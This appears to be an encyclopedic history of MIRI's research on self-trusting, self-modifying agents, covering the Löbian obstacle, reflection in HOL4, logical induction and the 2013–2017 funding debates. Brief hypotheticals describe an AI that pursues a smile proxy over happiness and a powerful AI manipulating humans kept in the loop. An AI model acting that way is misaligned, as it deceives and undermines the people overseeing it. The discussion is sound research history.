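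Fallenstein and Soares found another problem with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code, which acts on whatever its present theory proves. The machine cannot rule out that this theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory can prove that any plan is worth adopting, including the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that its present code might adopt the best possible plan because of an inconsistency, in which case no rewrite could be strictly better.

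In December 2014, MIRI released *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), which translated the proof into causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent is a point in the diagram that receives observations and affects other points. It can build a successor if its action can turn one of those points into an agent.

In the simplest version, the parent must be certain that its action will install the intended program. Soares relaxed this condition because cosmic rays, faults or rival agents may interfere. The parent then has to show only that the attempt is worthwhile given the chance of failure, assuming that a working successor will do no better than its default plan.

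That assumption makes the parent very cautious. In the example of the two registers, suppose that building the successor goes wrong 1% of the time, and that a faulty machine writes bad numbers and loses $1,000, for an average loss of $10. A working successor would probably earn $20, so the attempt would be worth almost $10. But the parent can count only the successor's default, which is to leave the registers at zero and earn nothing. The attempt then appears to lose $10, and the parent cannot approve it by this argument.

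Soares also described Botworld, a simulated grid he had designed with Fallenstein, where agents could check the conditions about their surroundings. Robots in Botworld can rewrite their own programs and build other robots. A robot that knows the rules can prove that its action will install a given program, but it still needs a theory that justifies trusting the theory its successor uses.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

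MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that researchers had done relatively little hands-on work on modelling a proof checker inside a proof checker, especially inside itself. Fallenstein worried that people who worked only on the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. She and Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, turned to HOL4, one of a family of programs that check proofs in higher-order logic. Higher-order logic allows general statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects.

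Kumar and other colleagues had already described HOL's logic inside HOL4 and proved that this inner copy is sound. This means that any statement provable in the copy is true in every model of it, or every interpretation of its symbols that makes its axioms true. But they could not conclude from this within HOL4 that such a statement was true in the ordinary sense, because the copy's word for "number" might refer to something other than HOL4's own numbers.

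Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, supplied the missing connection between the copy and HOL4 itself. Given a statement, their software constructs a model in which each of the copy's symbols means the same as the corresponding symbol in HOL4, and proves that the meanings match. Any statement the copy proves is true in every model, including this one, so it is also true in HOL4's own terms. The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It can produce a theorem of the form "if the copy proves φ, then φ" for almost any φ, including false ones.

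Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL4 cannot prove such theorems without an additional assumption, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The inner copy cannot use this assumption, so at this stage HOL4 is related to its copy as T₁ is to T₀.

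Some self-updating software needs only one level of trust. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file. If updates cannot change the update mechanism, the designers can verify that mechanism once. But if an update can replace the mechanism, each version must be able to trust the proofs that justify the next.

For this case Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a form of parametric polymorphism that MIRI by then called model polymorphism. Let "*v* is safe for *t* updates" mean that version *v*, and every version it permits, behaves safely through *t* updates. The argument then runs:

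1. The system installs version *v* only if it receives a proof that, for every number *t*, if there are *t* inaccessible cardinals of increasing size, then *v* is safe for *t* updates.
2. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem states that if there is such a proof, then for every *t*, if there are *t* + 1 of these cardinals, *v* really is safe for *t* updates.
3. Installing *v* is itself an update. So if there are *t* + 1 cardinals, and the original system behaves safely until it installs *v*, the original system is safe for *t* + 1 updates.
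4. This is the same kind of guarantee that the system demands of *v*, so *v* can use the same argument to approve its own replacements.

Each update uses up one cardinal and one step of the safety guarantee, so the two counts stay equal. The designers do not have to fix the number of updates in advance, but to guarantee safety for any number, they must assume that there are arbitrarily many of these cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, would provide them. Set theorists use that assumption fairly often, but it is a strong one to need for a proof that a computer will not overwrite a file.

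The work turned up difficulties that the theory had not predicted. According to MIRI, the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object. A symbol for lists, for example, covers both lists of numbers and lists of truth values. The software has to give each use a separate meaning in the model.

Fallenstein and Kumar compared their approach with Milawa, an existing proof checker that can replace itself. Milawa accepts a new checker only if given a proof that the new one proves nothing the old one could not. Goertzel and Dai had suggested nearly the same condition for the Gödel machine in 2004. Fallenstein and Kumar thought their method could support a version of HOL that accepts a new checker if everything it proves is *true*. The new checker could then prove things the old one could not, which Milawa's rule forbids.

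They had not built such a system or any other self-modifying program. They planned to develop simple agents in HOL next, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with an outside reviewer that the paper contained no worked example of a self-updating program. The paper also seemed to lack a checker that could run inside HOL and examine the proofs that come with an update. Soares reported that progress since then had been slow because HOL needed further development.

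### The open problems of July 2015

MIRI held a workshop on Vingean reflection in the summer of 2015. Afterwards Abram Demski, a participant who later worked at MIRI, wrote *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015), which describes the problems the group considered open. According to Demski, researchers already had designs that passed the two standard tests, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. They were dissatisfied with those designs but had trouble saying why, so the participants looked for harder tests.

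One was the *imitation problem*. An agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation, and it knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety. Taking the same action would save time. But with the descending theories, an agent can trust only agents that use later theories than its own, so it cannot trust a copy that uses the same one. With model polymorphism, the agent can trust the copy's future decisions but not the current one, because the copy has proved that the action is safe for K steps and the agent can conclude only that it is safe for K−1.

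A commenter doubted that an agent *should* pass this test, because if it took any action it expected itself to take, someone could get it to do anything by telling it that it was about to. Demski then specified that the copy must have made its decision without imitating anyone, or at least that any chain of imitators must lead back to an agent that worked out the decision itself. The chain of procrastinating agents contains no such agent.

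In the *notebook problem*, an AI runs short of memory and uses a notebook to record a theorem it has proved. A week later it needs the theorem and looks it up. It can tell that it must have proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it cannot infer in general that what it has proved is true, so it may have to prove the theorem again.

One remedy, which Demski credited to Weaver, lets the agent act on φ no matter how many layers of "it is provable that" precede it. This solves the notebook problem, but Demski noted that it fails the imitation test. An agent that watches its copy knows that the copy's proof has some number of these layers but cannot tell how many. The rule also leaves the original Löbian obstacle in place.

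The participants called their last test the *AI suicide problem*. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will remain safe if it keeps running, and may therefore prefer to destroy itself. An agent that uses the descending theories can instead rewrite itself to use the next theory, but it then prefers to do so every time it examines its own code. Model polymorphism lets the agent keep its code unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that this passes the test only technically, because the agent's only reason to trust its later self is that that self comes later.

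Demski's verdicts on the main designs were as follows:

| Test | Infinitely descending theories | Sound theories that prove the next consistent | Model polymorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Procrastination paradox | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Imitation problem | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AI suicide problem | Fail | Fail | Pass, but Yudkowsky disagreed |

Demski also listed two broader gaps. The first was whether Christiano's probabilistic reflection, which was known to allow procrastination, overcame the Löbian obstacle. As far as Demski knew, nobody had settled this. LaVictoire and Fallenstein spent the end of the workshop looking for a modified version that might use the step limit from model polymorphism. The second gap was decision theory. Most of the agents on the list only checked whether an action was safe, but a useful agent would also have to choose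 well among safe actions. LaVictoire had begun to address this by applying a proof-based form of updateless decision theory to the Löbian obstacle.

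## The dispute over whether the work was worth doing, 2013 to 2017

Most critics of the tiling work asked whether its theorems had anything to do with the AI systems people would eventually build, and whether anyone should be working on them so early. Few disputed the theorems themselves. The argument started in June 2013, in the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement of the tiling agents paper. By 2016 it had reached a large philanthropic funder, which commissioned outside reviews.

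### Why this model and not another

One commenter had read the first two pages of the paper and was not convinced that the problem mattered for AI safety. Yudkowsky replied that the paper was a step towards a tiling decision criterion, a rule that an agent could use to approve changes and pass on to its successors. He thought a self-improving AI with stable goals would need one. The commenter agreed that nobody should take stable goals for granted, but asked why agents that act on proofs were the right model. The commenter said that the Chinese economy is also a powerful process that improves itself, and that one could base a model of self-improving AI on that or on a dozen other things.

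Yudkowsky answered that such a paper would interest him if it showed how one economy could build another in which every price still derived from the same fixed prices for things valued for their own sake. He would see it as a completely different angle on how goals can survive self-modification.

This explains his choice of model. Researchers could state exactly what it meant for a proof-based agent to preserve a goal and check whether a design did so, and nobody had offered an economic model that allowed this. But it leaves open the commenter's question of whether results about proof-based agents apply to anything else.

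The commenter also thought it very likely that other activities, such as teaching people to think more rationally and spreading concern for global welfare, would reduce the risk from AI more efficiently. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI had spent years on such work before turning to mathematics. The staff member added that talented people had asked where to start on the technical problems, but had gone back to machine learning or finance because MIRI had no written list to give them.

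The two sides ended by agreeing on a summary of their disagreement. The commenter believed that AI research had made too little progress towards general intelligence for anyone to know of a research programme with a reasonable chance of success. Apart from that, the commenter did not think MIRI was doing anything particularly wrong, and would reconsider after learning that the field had advanced further.

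### Whether the obstacle affects humans

Another commenter pointed out that evolution had produced humans, who seem able to change themselves without being hindered by Löb's theorem, and asked for a plausible case where the theorem would cause an AI to fail. Someone working on probabilistic reflection gave the example of an agent that can destroy itself in exchange for $10. If the agent has no grounds for believing that its future decisions will be good, it has no reason to refuse. Participants in the 2015 workshop later used a similar case, the AI suicide problem, to test their designs.

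The same person thought the argument from evolution proved too much, because it would also imply that the first logicians need not have formalised mathematical reasoning, which evolution had already made humans fairly good at. Switching from proofs to probabilities weakened the proofs that self-trust was impossible, but nobody had yet proved that it was possible.

A third commenter had the opposite worry, that publicising the problem could help people who did not care about safety. An agent that makes plans has to predict its own later decisions, so the problem might be as much about making AI capable as about making it safe. The reply was that evolution had needed only a rough solution to planning, that a careless project could also manage with one, and that only a project that wanted its AI's goals to survive a very large number of rewrites would have to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

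These two defences are hard to reconcile, because the $10 example suggests that any sensible agent needs a solution, while the reply about evolution implies that a capable agent can do without one.

### Steinhardt's proposal

The most detailed technical exchange took place in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a LessWrong post in which Muehlhauser argued that important theoretical ideas often appear decades after people have the tools to find them. One of his examples was Christiano's probabilistic reflection. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had published on verification and attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop, replied that MIRI had oversold this result. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance, but added that nobody yet had a formal framework for the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

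Steinhardt gave two reasons to doubt that the Löbian obstacle mattered. Humans predict their own behaviour without difficulty, and researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about programs even though no general method works for every program.

Fallenstein thought the second point was not relevant. Rice's theorem, on which it relied, rules out a method that works for *all* programs, but methods exist for many useful classes of programs. Löb's theorem, by contrast, rules out the particular inference that a self-modifying AI would try to make.

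Steinhardt then described how an AI might modify itself safely. The AI's program runs in a loop, choosing an action, updating its model of the world, and calculating the utility of the result. The AI should replace the part that chooses actions only after verifying that, from some point on, the new version will always obtain more utility than the old one would have.

This is very hard to verify for an arbitrary replacement, but the AI can choose to consider only replacements that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every group that could follow each one. The list may include transitions that never happen, as long as it leaves out none that do. A computer can always answer the question for the resulting finite diagram. In the two-register example, the parent could build a successor that writes only pairs from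 a short list and check each pair in advance.

Steinhardt also mentioned the more general option of accepting any replacement that comes with a proof of its safety. Fallenstein replied that this was where MIRI's work began. People would consider such an AI safe because they trust its proofs, but the Löbian obstacle prevents the AI from approving a successor with the same rule on the same grounds. Examining each version individually would not solve the problem either, because a much smarter machine would design the millionth one.

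Steinhardt's finite method avoids the obstacle because the parent analyses everything the successor might do and never has to trust the successor's proofs. However, the parent can then approve only successors simple enough for it to analyse, and the Vingean principle was meant to rule this out as a general solution. Fallenstein showed that the obstacle returns as soon as an AI relies on a successor's future proofs, but not that a real AI would have to rely on them.

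Steinhardt said that this last gap was his real objection. He said that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, that MIRI had offered no concrete examples, and that everything he had seen in AI and verification counted against it. Fallenstein answered that she could supply formal toy models but not a realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI.

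She agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it was reliable enough. She imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. If it judged each change by careful human reasoning, she expected it either to end up with different values or to reject most of the changes because it wasn't confident enough in them. Formal proof was the only way she knew to get enough confidence. Steinhardt confirmed that this was roughly where they differed. Unlike her, he thought it likely that some form of reasoning closer to a human's would both avoid the obstacle and be safe enough.

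Another participant tried to make the question concrete by imagining an AI with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its code, including the safety module, if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would really reject a change from one sorting algorithm to a faster one.

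It need not, because one can prove that the two algorithms give the same results, as Dai had argued about theorem provers in 2004. The hard case is a new safety module that reasons better than the old one and would approve actions the old one could not assess.

The same participant noted that experts in AI and verification had mostly ignored MIRI's idea or denied its importance, and concluded that MIRI was probably mistaken. Someone at MIRI replied that MIRI had not tried very hard to reach these experts and had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference. MIRI did not expect them to be interested, because it thought AI systems that heavily modify themselves were at least 15 years away.

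### The strategy conversation of October 2013

In October 2013, Steinhardt also took part in a meeting called by Holden Karnofsky, later the executive director of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had often talked with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, about why they thought MIRI's strategy was bad, and he wanted to hear what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were trying to do. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January.

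Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to an AI project that was about to destroy the world. He thought a project would have to build its system with safety in mind from the start. Steinhardt was less sure. He thought developers could add safety later in the process as the amount of technical work on it grew. He also questioned whether reflection was an important problem in AI and whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

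Much of the meeting was about proof and statistical testing. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees under the conditions they assume. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change, he would trust the next draw. But he said an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because, at first, this is its only way of making them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it does that instead of making people happy.

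Steinhardt and Amodei found an AI with such a crude picture of happiness implausible, because it would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood perfectly well how this picture differed from real happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. He argued that wrong predictions tend to expose mistaken beliefs, but that a mistaken goal produces no such warning.

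Amodei summed up the disagreement. Both sides accepted that a general AI would be far harder to predict than, say, a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether to try harder to obtain formal guarantees or to move towards statistical ones. Steinhardt favoured the statistical approach, while Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's own reasoning, which could itself be probabilistic, rather than about the outside world.

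He was also relaxed about many components that nobody could fully understand. He would accept a vision system based on statistical learning, for example, because it only supplies beliefs. He was nervous about learned components that chose actions, especially when those actions included changes to the AI's own code.

Karnofsky objected mainly to the timing. He agreed that someone would eventually have to solve the philosophical problems, but he expected researchers to have better tools once they had more advanced AI to experiment on. Trying to solve the problems in advance by pure theory seemed odd to him. Yudkowsky answered that people who did not know what an ideal solution looked like would try to rely on improvised fixes, such as keeping humans in the loop, and that a powerful AI would manipulate those humans. He also expected AI to improve too suddenly for anyone to learn from a series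 of small disasters how to prevent a large one.

None of these objections disputed the mathematics. A reader could accept every theorem in the tiling agents paper and still agree with Karnofsky that it was too early to do this work.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities, considered a grant to MIRI and found its research unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, three of them papers and the fourth an unpublished result on logical induction. Only the fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in HOL, dealt directly with self-trust. Open Philanthropy had asked for the selection to favour work by MIRI's newer staff, partly because older work might have involved Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.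 The five therefore did not include the tiling agents paper.

Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the unpublished result after hearing it presented in person. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

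They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research that Open Philanthropy might fund. They held the second conclusion more tentatively, and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable. But they strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the output they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

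The HOL paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), called the work an important milestone. As far as the reviewer knew, it was the first system in a general-purpose theorem prover to support a tower of reflective reasoning of any chosen height. The reviewer also estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

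The two advisers who reviewed the paper also thought well of the technical work, but doubted that it would matter for AI. One expected future systems to rely mainly on heuristics and to use logic only where it was useful. This adviser thought that even a theorem-proving AI would have easier ways to avoid the problem, such as starting with enough extra axioms for any finite number of successors, or modifying only certain parts of itself. The same adviser rated the paper less promising than most safety research.

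The other adviser rated it about as promising as most, reasoning that mathematical proof had been powerful in the past, that people did not fully understand how to apply it to self-modifying systems, and that nobody who thought the question obvious had seriously engaged with it. Still, this adviser expected that an AI could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence humans use, and that people would train AI systems whose reliability they could establish only by testing.

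The other two papers with published reviews were received less well, and some of the criticism was mathematical. One outside reviewer of a paper on learning from delayed feedback found gaps in its main proof, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. A reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence, a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, accepted its theorems but saw no reason why the properties they established were the right ones to want.

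### What MIRI disputed

Soares replied in writing in September 2016. He acknowledged that the proof about delayed feedback was a bit loose, and MIRI published clarifications. He also agreed that neither of the two weaker papers was compelling alone. They were valuable because they showed that two reasonable standards for mathematical guesswork were hard to satisfy together, which led to the result on logical induction.

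Soares's main corrections concerned MIRI's reasons for using logic. One adviser had written that MIRI expected good reasoning of any kind to resemble logical reasoning closely enough to meet the same obstacles. Soares replied that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. He said MIRI used logic only because it lacked better tools, and would switch when they existed. He agreed that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into similar problems with self-trust, an intuition MIRI wanted to turn into a theory.

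Soares argued that the problem still mattered even if agents used heuristics, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably will not work very well either. MIRI could have chosen a large number of successors and given its agents enough axioms for that many, but it regarded the Löbian obstacle as a symptom of a poor understanding of self-reference and hoped that studying the symptom would reveal the cause. MIRI had also tried dividing the agent into modules and found that this did not help.

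He traced the remaining disagreement to two questions, neither of which a reviewer could settle by reading a paper about HOL. He thought that aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also thought basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing what kind of AI came first.

MIRI recorded its expectations before the reviews came in. Soares gave the HOL paper a 10% chance of a good response from outside reviewers, so their praise was a surprise. He was more accurate about its importance for AI risk, which he thought the advisers would most likely rate as "bad". Yudkowsky had warned that difficult proofs were a poor measure of progress. He thought they showed where MIRI was still confused, and that the ideas that would eventually make AI safe would probably look simple once found. If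 he was right, reviewers should not have judged the work by its technical difficulty. But his view left outsiders with little basis for judging it, and Open Philanthropy could not think of a clearly better way to do so.

### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Most of its reasons for giving the $500,000 had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, and expected the grant to bring more people into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

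Doubt about its own verdict also mattered, because few people were qualified to judge the research. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

The next grant came sooner than planned and was much larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of its annual budget. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed the logical induction work very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical that the research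 was valuable, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

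## Logical induction and its theorem on self-trust

In 2012 Wei Dai suggested that the Löbian obstacle might disappear once AI systems could judge how likely a mathematical statement is. Ordinary probability theory has no method for this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so probability theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if the reasoner has not had time to compute the digit.

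Five MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, released the paper in September 2016. It grew out of MIRI's attempts to meet two earlier standards for mathematical guesswork at once. MIRI (2016) made it the main news of its October newsletter and pointed to discussions on the blogs Shtetl-Optimized and n-Category Café. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), it was possibly the organisation's most significant technical result up to then.

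### A market in mathematical sentences

The method treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means the system gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

The traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell each day based on all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

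A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the theorem prover proves that sentence. After that, it gains 50 cents every day. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Traders can make money without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a 10-cent profit. Each trader needs to notice only one kind of mistake, but a logical inductor has to correct every kind that an efficient trader could keep profiting from.

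The difficult part is setting prices that depend on the trades when the trades also depend on the prices. For example, if traders buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price balances the market. "Logical Induction" avoids this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then have some price in between at which it does neither.

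The algorithm that produces the prices works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the efficient traders and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It gives them limited budgets and combines their orders into those of a single trading firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the firm's trades gain at most $1/2ⁿ, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the firm's orders are continuous.
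4. The firm's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. So neither the firm nor any of the traders can exploit the market.

Logical inductors learn patterns long before they can check them. The paper describes a program that takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor eventually learns to be nearly certain, by day *n*, that the output for input *n* will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the program wouldn't finish running until long after day *n*. A parent needs this kind of knowledge to judge a successor without simulating it.

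### The theorem

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, being runnable on a computer and being hard to exploit. Ten others, including self-trust, followed from that design.

A logical inductor learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it could tell that a price of 30 cents would probably rise to 60 by next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Today's price therefore approaches the price that the inductor expects later, averaged over the possibilities.

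The self-trust theorem is about cases where the later price is high. To state it exactly requires some notation:

- φ₁, φ₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and δ₁, δ₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions.
- p₁, p₂, … is a sequence of probabilities. An efficiently computable sequence of continuous formulas gives each pₙ from the prices up to day *n*.
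- *f*(*n*) is a day later than *n*, and the time needed to calculate it is at most polynomial in *f*(*n*).
- qₙ is the price of φₙ on day *f*(*n*).
- Iₙ measures on a sliding scale whether qₙ is above pₙ. It is 0 if qₙ is at most pₙ, it is 1 if qₙ is at least pₙ + δₙ, and it rises in a straight line in between.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Eₙ stands for an expected value according to the prices on day *n*.

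The theorem is:

*Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ)*

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but any shortfall shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In words, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of about *p* or more, conditional on its later giving that sentence a probability above *p*.

For example, suppose the inductor assigns a 20% chance to the price of some sentence φ being 97 cents next month, and an 80% chance to it being 10 cents. Let *p* be 0.95 and δ be 0.01. Then I is 1 if the price is 97 cents and 0 if it is 10 cents, so the right side of the formula is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The inductor must therefore assign a probability of at least about 19% to "φ is true and its price next month will be 97 cents". Since it assigns only 20% to that price, its probability for φ given that price must be at least about 95%. But its price for φ today is only about 0.2 ×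 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 27 cents. It now assigns φ a low probability, but would assign it a high one on learning that its later price will be high.

This reading comes from dividing both sides of the formula by Eₙ(Iₙ), which is 0.2 here. If the inductor considered later confidence less and less likely over time, the remaining error could be large relative to Eₙ(Iₙ), and the theorem would barely constrain what the inductor believes conditional on that confidence.

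The theorem follows from a more general one:

1. Take any weight between 0 and 1 that depends efficiently and continuously on the prices up to day *f*(*n*). In the limit, today's expected value of 1(φₙ) times the weight equals today's expected value of qₙ times the weight.
2. Let the weight be Iₙ. Then Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) approaches Eₙ(qₙ · Iₙ).
3. Iₙ is above 0 only when qₙ is above pₙ. So qₙ · Iₙ is never less than pₙ · Iₙ, which gives the inequality.

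The argument does not require the inductor to predict the reasoning that will lead to the later price. It can trust conclusions it cannot yet reach, much as the Vingean principle requires.

### Why Löb's theorem does not block it

Löb's theorem concerns systems that prove "if φ is provable, then φ". A logical inductor only makes estimates, with errors that shrink over time, and does not prove anything of this form about its own prices. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he did not prove that such agents can tile.

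Avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to make self-trust possible, because other self-referential sentences could still prevent it. Let φ be the sentence "the price of this sentence next month will be below 50 cents". The inductor can work out today that φ is false if its price next month is 50 cents or more. Trusting its later self in that case would be a mistake, so a theorem with a sharp cut-off at 50 cents would be false.

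The sliding scale solves this problem. Next month the traders will push the price so close to 50 cents that none of them can tell which side it is on. The inductor gives φ a probability near zero if it supposes that the price will be exactly 50 cents, but about one half if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents. It can therefore trust its later self in general and still disagree with it about a paradox. Christiano's probabilistic reflection had also relied on a small margin of error.

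Gödel's theorem still applies to the theory that the inductor learns from. An inductor that uses Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and its probability for that statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to be nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has *g*(*n*) symbols or fewer. A logical inductor can therefore come to regard a proof of 1 + 1 = 8 in its own theory as extremely unlikely at any length that matters in practice, whereas the parent in the register example could not rule out such a proof.

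### From beliefs to successors

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe logical inductors as placing strong trust in their own reasoning, but this trust is guaranteed only in the limit. The algorithm is extremely slow, and there is no computable bound on how long its beliefs take to become good. James Payor, discussing his post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), noted that the theory requires only that the disturbances to an inductor's beliefs be finite over an infinite future. These disturbances could still be serious when an agent has to decide whether to trust a successor.

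A logical inductor also does not act or choose which questions to think about. Its "later self" is the same market on a later day, with more theorems and computing time. The parent in the register example has to judge a different program, which will set the registers and may build further programs. To approve it, the parent needs to know what will happen if that program takes control, and the self-trust theorem does not cover this.

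### A chocolate-loving program

In June 2017 the LessWrong user cousin_it studied the approval of successors without using probabilities. The model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* is a simpler version of Fallenstein's game with Professor Quirrell. Someone asks a program X either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, as do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that reports which sentences Peano arithmetic proves.

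A program that accepts only provable winners is itself a winner, but it rejects its own code because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it wins. The post then tries a rule inspired by the programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with the help of Löb's theorem. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This fails badly:

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves the sentence. Then X accepts Y.
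2. If X is a winner, every program it accepts is a winner, so Y is a winner. The sentence is therefore true.
3. Peano arithmetic can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence, whatever Y is.

X therefore accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

The rule that works counts how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The program X, which follows this rule, always accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves will never lose.

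X cannot lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. The programs it accepts then cannot lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three. The same argument extends to any number of steps, so X is a winner.

Löb's theorem is no longer a problem, because the second line of the failed argument now loses a step. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose within ten steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within nine. A similar loss of one step protects Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, although cousin_it was not sure how the two were related.

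A commenter thought that "steps" meant steps of computation, in which case X would accept a program that first runs X to the end and then refuses chocolate. The author explained that "steps" meant programs in the chain and edited the post. Dai proposed another rule by email, close to his 2012 entry in Quirrell's game. His program accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that Dai's program would reject. cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting test but fails Dai's.

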